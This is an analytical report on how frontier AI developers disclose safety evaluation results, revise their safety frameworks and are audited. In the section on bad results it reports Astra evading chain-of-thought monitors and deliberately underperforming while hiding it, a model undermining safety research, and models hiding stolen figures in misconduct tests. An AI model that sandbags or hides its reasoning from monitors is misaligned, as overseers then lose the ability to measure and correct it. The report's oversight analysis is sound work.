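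When a model passes a threshold's tests, its developer can accept that the model has reached the threshold and add safeguards. OpenAI did this for Astra at the High level in biology, so it matters less that two of the four tests may be saturated and that OpenAI may retire them. The difficulty is with OpenAI's next threshold, Critical, which a model reaches if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human help.

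OpenAI used four tests of related skills, three of them new, because researchers can't ask a group of people to make a new pathogen and use their success rate as a baseline. It set a threshold for each new test after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that doing so was difficult. Astra fell well short of all three thresholds. On the older test, which involves predicting whether altered viral shells will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the experts advising OpenAI had favoured a threshold of 0.500, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have exceeded it.

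OpenAI's latest biology section is more detailed than its predecessors in some respects, but its most important conclusion is harder to verify. Outsiders can check a human baseline by giving more virologists the same questions, but a threshold chosen by 14 experts is hard to check unless the developer publishes what each expert was asked and how much the answers varied. The new tests also use unpublished laboratory data, so models can't have learned the answers in training, but outsiders can't repeat the tests.

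Anthropic also relies on judgement for the more dangerous level, which is helping to create new chemical or biological weapons. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model can help with known weapons but has not reached the level for new ones. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that led it to judge that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level either.

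Such comparisons are convincing when the new model is clearly weaker than one the developer has already assessed. Anthropic could say in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. It made a similar argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. But Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many tests, so the older model no longer sets an upper limit. McCaslin and colleagues warned that a series of small improvements can add up to a dangerous one. Readers therefore need to know which weaknesses remain and how Anthropic would recognise that a later model had overcome them.

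Retiring saturated tests can look like selective disclosure, because a high score on a test of dangerous ability is bad news. Readers can partly tell the two apart by checking whether the developer announced the change in advance, reported a final result and introduced a harder test. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 card that two of its biology tests might be saturated, but still reported their results for Astra.

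OpenAI also published final results for two other biology tests that it is retiring for different reasons. Astra scored 0 percent on one and 11 percent on the other. OpenAI said that the name of a setting in the first test had given some earlier versions of the model part of the answer, and that the second measured agreement with another AI model rather than with laboratory results. Both scores looked reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to drop either test to hide bad news. It also retired cyber tests that had become too easy, but retiring them didn't help it deny the danger, because it declared in the same card that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

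### Evidence on automating AI research

The same problem affects conclusions about whether a model can do AI research by itself. OpenAI replaced earlier tests because one was becoming saturated and another contained problems that models couldn't solve under test conditions. Its five current tests include 41 real faults from its own research that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78 percent).

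This test is more realistic than a set of short coding questions, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's private research code. The company says the result is still below its threshold for High capability, but its written discussion doesn't give that threshold. Each fault is worth 2.4 percentage points, and without the threshold readers can't tell whether Astra needed to solve one more fault to reach it or several.

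Anthropic relies on a broader judgement about its own work. It concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. It also says that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI, and that outside testing supported its conclusion. Anthropic was already finding such decisions difficult in 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, described Anthropic's choice to keep that model at the existing safety level as "non-trivial".

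Whether progress has doubled in speed depends heavily on how Anthropic measures it. The company had earlier reported that staff using Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive. That can be true without progress doubling in speed if development also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for large training runs. If staff work takes up half of the development time, making it four times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.6. The whole process would become twice as fast if staff work took up two thirds of the time. Readers can't judge how close Anthropic is to its threshold without knowing that share and how the company separates the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and computing power.

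This gives a company a lot of freedom to reach a convenient conclusion, even if it is trying to be honest. Samadi suggests that readers should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's conclusions on AI research, the step from measurement to claim is hard to follow.

### Reporting bad results

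OpenAI prominently reports one of Astra's most worrying results, stating in its opening summary that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. When told to control some feature of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

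OpenAI also told the models to underperform deliberately on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably. This weakens confidence in its other tests, since a low score could mean that the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI notes that Astra showed this ability when instructed to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

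Astra's system card also qualifies some results that look good. Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that the model may have remembered old software flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. In another set of tests, Astra's misconduct was easier to detect from its actions than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily. If OpenAI had published only the score, readers could easily have mistaken this clumsiness for better behaviour.

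Anthropic also reports setbacks in the summary of its Opus 5.5 card. The model got worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic has also revised its assessment of misalignment risk. In the July 2026 card for Opus 5, it cited its assessment that Fable 5 posed a very low risk, but by September it described that risk as low. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

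These disclosures show that the two companies publish some unfavourable results, but not how many they held back. OpenAI had already published monitoring results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers would have noticed if it had dropped the subject for Astra. The theory of repeated disclosure predicts that a company will keep reporting in that situation, but we can infer little from this about tests that OpenAI has never mentioned.

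### The Simula critique

Researchers at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety argued that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, disclosed bad news but played it down. They compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the model. The comparison covered how open the companies were and whether outsiders could verify their claims.

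The researchers mainly objected that Anthropic gave several safety setbacks little prominence under a reassuring headline. The setbacks included a greater tendency to undermine safety research (found by a UK government institute), weaker resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other material, and poorer handling of self-harm. The researchers called this reporting the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model more favourably than the evidence justified.

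The card only partly supports that charge. In the executive summary, where most readers would see it, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It says that changes to the standing instructions in its own Claude app had largely dealt with the problem. That reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because people who use the model through another company's product may not benefit from those instructions.

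The disagreement over malicious instructions comes partly from which earlier model Mythos 5 is compared with. Anthropic described it as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with scores between the two on some tests. On those tests Mythos 5 did worse than one of its predecessors, so a critic can fairly call the result a regression even though "comparable" is also a fair description. Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by stating in the summary which model did better.

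Simula also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depended on private testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar limitations at OpenAI and Google, and comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic provided more information than either company about rival models and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions or answers in training, but it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

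Simula's summary gives qualitative judgements without scores, so readers have to compare the passages themselves to assess the criticism of tone. The criticism of a hidden safeguard is easier to check. The researchers objected that Anthropic had added a measure that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. They appear to mean a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models. In a revised card, Anthropic says that this safeguard now switches the user to an Opus model and is now the same kind of safeguard as Fable 5's others. Anthropic doesn't say whether criticism prompted the change.

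### Corrections after publication

Developers now revise system cards after release, often for the better. In its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. It later corrected this to say that it had used a mixture of the public training and test questions. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions with scores on a separate private set that it had not used in training.

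Small edits can also change the scope of a commitment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one about "all future frontier models". It explained that this matched the original wording in the Opus 4.5 card. Without the word "frontier", the commitment would have covered more models. Readers know about the change only because Anthropic listed it in the change log.

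Nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had configured wrongly. It also expanded its account of the alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable in other settings. In the same round of edits, it removed, "to reduce confusion", a chart comparing how often models reason about how they are being graded or monitored. To judge that decision, readers need a copy of the card saved before 9 September.

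## Can readers tell when a developer changes its safety commitments?

Readers can usually tell only in part, because developers who revise a safety framework often name the subjects that changed without identifying the commitments they weakened. This makes safety reports harder to judge, since a system card may comply with the current framework only because the developer loosened it.

### Which version applied?

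To check whether a developer kept its commitments, readers need the framework in force when it wrote the report. Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times since 2025. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder.

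Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one. A model would reach it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the threshold to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 added that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

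Anthropic said that its staff had become four times as productive. That could have suggested that a model had crossed the threshold as worded in February, but not as worded in April. Zhu points out that auditors who read only the latest version accept every unannounced change as their new baseline.

### Measuring silent revision

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found, and each developer's account of its changes. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. The earlier versions contained 536 of these, and nearly all the rest were new in the later versions.

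A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether strongly ("we must") or weakly ("we may"). Zhu looked for the counterpart of each commitment in the next version and recorded one of six outcomes. The table illustrates each outcome with an invented commitment, "We will test every model for cyber risk every six months."

| Outcome | What the next version contains |
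|---|---|
| Retained | The same promise, perhaps reworded or in another section |
| Strengthened | "We will test every model for cyber risk every three months." |
| Weakened | "We may test models for cyber risk every six months." |
| Removed | Nothing on the subject |
| Relocated | Nothing binding, but the promise survives in a separate document or a list of recommendations |
| Added | A promise with no earlier counterpart, such as "We will let an outside body repeat the test." |

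A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account could be a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). Zhu counted a change as announced if the reader would learn both facts, partly announced if the reader would learn which commitment or group of commitments changed but not how, and silent otherwise.

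Microsoft only partly announced one change in its 2026 revision. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and it changed this to at least every twelve months. In the changelog it wrote "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers learned that the schedule had changed but not that the discussions could become half as frequent.

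Zhu calculates two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes, announces four, partly announces three and says nothing about three. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (3 + 3)/10, or 60 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only the three changes the developer never mentioned, is 3/10, or 30 percent.

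### What developers left out

Developers published an account of their changes for eight of the 12 pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64 percent if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they don't (the lenient rate). The strict rate ranged from 48 percent for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86 percent for Microsoft's.

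The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its changes, so Zhu left them out of both rates. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. In one of these changes, in June 2026, xAI stopped requiring a dishonesty rate below one half on a test called MASK before deploying its systems, and substituted a general promise to apply risk acceptance criteria.

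Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments or made them less specific without clear justification. They noted that a company might have learned that a commitment was badly designed, or might have changed only what it told the public. Without a changelog or stated reasons, outsiders struggle to tell either case from a real weakening.

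Zhu also found that when developers changed an existing commitment, they usually loosened it. Of 306 such changes, 230 (75 percent) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it out of the framework. Counting the 173 newly added commitments as well lowers the share to 48 percent, so developers added or strengthened about as many commitments as they loosened. A third of the additions came from Meta's 2026 revision. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a promise to pause development counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting.

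On the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers therefore gave some indication of weakenings about as often as of strengthenings, but with weakenings they were less likely to make clear what had changed.

Much of the difference also comes from Google DeepMind, which made 23 weakenings in two revisions and fully announced none of them. In one revision, it removed "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI progress while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without those two revisions, the strict rates are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for strengthenings. The pattern holds in seven of the eight pairs, but four of those seven contain four or fewer strengthenings each.

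### How reliable are the figures?

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments. A version of Claude helped with the first round, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries one by one. Repeat runs of the model did not match some of the results, so Zhu rechecked 249 entries against a blind re-coding by the same model. This lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent. The strict rate is therefore more stable, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a mention must be to count.

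Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on what had happened to each commitment, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The two models put the sample's strict rate at 52 and 55 percent, close to Zhu's 58. All the coding models were made by Anthropic, whose own revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes, so it would be useful for people or another company's model to repeat the coding.

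Eight pairs from six developers are also too few for precise estimates. Zhu gives an uncertainty range of 59 to 69 percent for the strict rate, but calculates it as if every change were independent. Changes in the same revision share one changelog, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides commitments. In the example of ten changes, splitting one silent change into three would raise the strict rate from 60 to 67 percent (8 of 12). Zhu tested the effect of this by counting each section of a framework once and treating it as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. Under this generous standard, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

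### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

When Anthropic explained the changes in version 3.0 of its safety policy, it discussed the most controversial one at length but left others out. In version 2.2, the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 commits it to delay in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, the world could end up less safe.

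The old pledge was less firm than it sounded, because a footnote, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But it turned its planned protection against theft by state-backed attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry, and it removed radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from the policy without explanation. In return, it promised regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and, in limited circumstances, outside review.

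Anthropic has published redlines for version 2.2 of its policy and every later version except 3.0, the largest revision. It promised in the policy to record the differences from the previous version in the changelog, but the entry for 3.0 is two sentences and a link to the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave detailed reasons for moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments", but it never used the word "pause", and it described the new policy's main elements without listing individual changes.

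Zhu counted 86 material changes in this revision. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. Zhu counted the end of the pledge to pause as announced because readers could tell that Anthropic was loosening its unilateral commitments as a group. For the same reason, Zhu also counted as announced the removal of a promise to delete a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) in certain circumstances. Few readers would have guessed that removal from the announcement, so even the strict rate can overstate how much developers announce.

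Anthropic silently removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only item on the list was the ability to enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks, the area in which Anthropic reported a large jump for Mythos Preview later that spring. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying so in the announcement.

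Readers can sometimes find changes that a developer doesn't announce. Williams and Freund compared the two versions and noticed that the references to cyber operations were missing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was also more direct than the official announcement. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". Zhu excludes such posts and counts only the company's own published account of a revision.

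Readers disagreed about how much the openness mattered. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the change was "massive" because the old policy had read as unconditional. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the new policy but thought that dropping commitments openly was more honest than silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view, though they worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

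Anthropic had already changed the pledge once. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever it couldn't follow its own safety procedures. Version 2.0, released in 2024, let it use interim measures instead, though Anthropic stated in the changelog that it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. Anthropic could dispute that, since version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training in some cases.

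### Should developers give reasons or list every change?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU Code calls for a changelog explaining how and why they changed. Zhu argues that a general description can satisfy both. For example, Microsoft's line about its "update cadence" gives a reason without stating the change. The strict rate of silent revision was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but these rates give no sign that it reduced silent revision.

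Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Microsoft would then have had to report that it had changed its commitment to discuss its framework from at least every six months to at least every twelve. Readers would still need the reason for a change to judge whether it was sensible, so the requirement to list changes should supplement the requirement to justify them.

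Developers can list their changes and explain them. In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic listed five changes and explained most of them. One change was to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees rather than all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information was too sensitive to circulate that widely.

Publishing a redline is the easiest way to show every change, and it works well for small revisions. Zhu traced all 61 commitments between versions 3.0 and 3.1 and found five material changes, all of which appear among the redline's 15 edits. Anthropic's two written summaries described three of the five fully, one partly and one not at all. But a redline doesn't explain which edits matter, and for two of the five changes, readers couldn't tell from it whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0,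 a redline would probably mark most of the document, so a written list of changes would help readers more.

The evidence that longer lists help is weak. Across the eight pairs, developers that published more items in their accounts tended to have lower strict rates (a correlation of −0.58), but dividing the number of items by the number of changes nearly eliminates the correlation (−0.13). Microsoft published six items covering 21 changes, and most of those changes were still unclear. The case for requiring developers to list their changes therefore depends on the list being complete.

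Outsiders can check whether a developer's list of changes to its framework is complete by comparing the two public versions. They can't check a system card this way, because they can't see the test results that the developer leaves out. The EU's AI Office already receives each signatory's updates and could compare framework versions routinely.

Readers can check what a developer changed only if old versions remain available. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can see its changelog but can't verify it. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. In one of them, Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed existing frontier capabilities to only those that exceed them. A duty to list changes would have to cover such replacements and require developers to keep every version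 public.

The developer would also decide which changes were "material", a term that SB 53 doesn't define. Critics could easily use a list of weakened promises against developers, who might then write vaguer commitments that they never need to revise.

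## What does external assurance check, and who provides it?

Outside bodies mostly check AI developers by testing their models. Fewer check whether a developer's statements are true, and no arrangement in force at the end of 2026 requires anyone to certify that a safety report left out nothing important. People call all this work "auditing", so a developer can say outsiders audited its model even if nobody compared its report with its records.

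### Four kinds of check

Suppose a system card contains this invented claim:

> Model X completed 3 of 20 simulated attacks on company networks. We therefore judge that it adds little to the risk of cyberattacks.

Suppose also that the developer ran this test five times with slightly different set-ups, and the model completed 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 attacks. The average is 5.8, almost double the published figure. The developer also tested whether the model could write convincing fraudulent emails, but didn't mention the worrying result.

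An outside body could test the model itself. If it ran simulated attacks and the model completed 8 of 20, readers would learn that the model was more capable than the card suggested. They couldn't conclude that the developer had hidden anything, because the outsiders may have used better prompts. The outsiders would discover the problem with fraudulent emails only if they thought to test for it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, also warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

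Another option is to review the report's argument. A reviewer would ask whether 3 successes out of 20 imply little risk, since a human hacker might be able to finish the attacks that the model only started. The reviewer might also notice that the card reports a single run and no range. But without the developer's records, the reviewer would have to take its word about the other runs.

A verifier needs those records to confirm the stated facts. They would count the successful attacks in the log of the published run and check that the developer had tested the version it released. The claim would pass, because the model did complete 3 of 20 attacks in that run.

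To certify that nothing material was missing, an auditor would instead start from the developer's full list of tests and look for each one in the card. This would reveal the other four runs and the test on fraudulent emails.

| Check | Would it catch a false score? | Would it catch a developer publishing only its most reassuring run? | Would it catch an unmentioned test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Perhaps, if the outside result is very different | Perhaps, for the same reason | Only if outsiders test the same ability |
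| Reviewing the argument | Only if the figures conflict | It could raise the question | Only if the reviewer expected that test |
| Verifying stated facts | Yes | Only if the card claims to include every run | No |
| Certifying completeness | Only if combined with verification | Yes | Yes, if the developer kept honest records |

Auditors usually check a sample, which works well for finding widespread omissions but poorly for finding rare ones. If a developer ran 40 tests and published 30, an auditor who picks five at random from the internal list has a 78 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing from the report. If the developer hid only one result, the chance falls to 12.5 percent, and the auditor would have to check 38 of the 40 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. To detect selective disclosure, auditors should therefore check every test of the most dangerous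 abilities and sample only the rest.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish between two degrees of confidence. For one of them, reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say a statement is free from material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to affect readers' decisions. The Illinois General Assembly repeats the American profession's definition in a bill on compliance examinations, which require the accountant to obtain reasonable assurance and give an opinion in a written report.

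Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and mostly involves asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures. Accountants word its conclusion negatively. For Model X, they might write that nothing they saw suggested a material error in the cyber results. With reasonable assurance, they could write that, in their opinion, the results were free from material error.

Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. Readers of AI audits could also mistake assurance that a report is accurate for assurance that the model is safe, when an auditor can give reasonable assurance on a report that accurately describes a dangerous model.

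### Four proposed levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) adapts these ideas to AI companies and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It defines an audit as using non-public information to verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, so a high-level audit could find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

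| Level | Time | Rough cost | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are mostly true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous access | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
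| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of one model and can switch its safety classifiers on and off. They also see a few internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. They probably wouldn't discover Model X's four unpublished runs, because they rely on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of this level, and concede that people in some other professions wouldn't call such work an audit.

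AAL-2 gives auditors partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, and look for signs that it deliberately underperformed. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at this level to find "cherry-picking of favorable evaluation results" in the areas they sample. Auditors would therefore find the omitted runs of Model X if their sample included the cyber tests.

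At AAL-3, auditors have full access to every model and can examine any system or decision. They read internal communications about safety and follow major training runs as they happen. An oversight body receives their unredacted reports, and someone other than the company pays the auditors. They should be able to detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs.

AAL-4 is for situations where the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, test hardware for tampering, use logs that nobody can secretly alter, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms-control treaty verification and think it might be needed for an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-4 is the only level where they list selective disclosure of systems and practices as something auditors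 can detect.

They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Cost isn't the main obstacle for large developers, since even $600,000 is about 0.1 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under state law.

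Certifying that one system card is complete should be much easier than reaching AAL-4. At that level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to detect hidden models and falsified records, which requires a full account of the company's computing power. An auditor with the full test log for one model could confirm that the card included every test, assuming the log was genuine. This would catch a developer that kept honest records but published only the good results, which takes far less planning than forging a log.

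### What makes a finding trustworthy?

External assurance depends most on access, and according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary customers had. Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting more, including trade secrets, privacy law and the risk of theft. But companies already share secrets with potential buyers during mergers, often in isolated "clean rooms" with a small team bound to confidentiality. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the tests, though only on small systems that customers don't use. Evaluators need this protection too, because a company that sees the test questions can train its next model on them.

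If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should infer that the missing information is unfavorable, as some accounting standards allow. Auditors would then be making this inference for readers, who often fail to make it themselves. In the disclosure experiments, many receivers were too trusting about missing information.

The choice of scope can also make an accurate finding misleading. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well protected while the company's staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. A company might add a new tool after the audit, or secure its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on its training servers. Auditors therefore need to be able to choose their own methods and follow up unexpected problems. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate the terms privately,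 case by case. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for these agreements, AEF-1, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. In other fields, a common rule treats a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers, with equal fees from each, would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 percent limit and seven to meet the 15 percent limit. Zhu found only twelve developers that had published safety frameworks, so such a firm would need to serve most of the industry, find other kinds of clients, or be funded another way, such as through an industry levy.

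Many of the people qualified to audit AI companies also own shares in them, so excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit but let other team members own them if they disclosed their holdings.

A company that can edit or block an audit's findings can undo much of the audit's benefit. The company still needs some chance to correct factual errors and remove dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues propose letting it comment at set points and recording its objections in the final report, with the auditor's replies where appropriate.

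Auditors also depend on employees being willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators unless the company makes clear what they can share.

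Audit findings also go out of date. Anthropic published system cards for six Opus models between November 2025 and September 2026, so a yearly audit of its latest Opus model would have missed most of them. Findings about a company's processes for making safety decisions should last longer. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing these processes once or twice a year, reviewing models after major releases or incidents, and using software to monitor settings that change daily. Each finding would state the model version and safeguards it applied to, and would lapse if either changed materially. However, there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

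### Who checks AI developers now?

| Arrangement | What it checks | Is it binding? | When does it start? | Are the findings published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models and safeguards | No | Under way since 2024 | Some appear in system cards |
| Non-profit evaluators | Models, some risk reports and incidents | Only by contract | Under way | Depends on the agreement |
| Commercial testers | Mostly models | Only by contract | Under way | Depends on the agreement |
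| Outside review under Anthropic's policy | Risk reports, in limited circumstances | Only while Anthropic keeps the policy | February 2026 | METR's review of an earlier report is public |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, deployment and safety practices | No | Anthropic has named its first evaluator. OpenAI was finalising contracts in October 2026 | Not settled |
| White House accord | Safety practices | No | Signed on September 29, 2026 | Left open |
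| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks and reports | Yes, for large developers | January 1, 2028 | Yes, with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | The qualifications and conduct of auditors | Yes, for auditors | January 1, 2029 | The company receives the audit report and the law doesn't require it to publish |

Government institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for income. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2024 the two companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs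 AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Non-profit evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They mainly test models, but METR has also begun to investigate incidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method: reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the model's behaviour. Such an investigation comes closer to verifying a company's account than an ordinary test does, but it begins only after something has gone wrong.

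Commercial testers can work for many developers, but the developer may control who sees the results. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced tests designed jointly with the American institute and said developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. If developers decide after seeing their scores, the institute will receive a biased selection of results.

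Outside reviewers working under Anthropic's policy can examine the whole argument of a risk report, but Anthropic wrote the conditions for these reviews and can change them.

### The promises of September 2026

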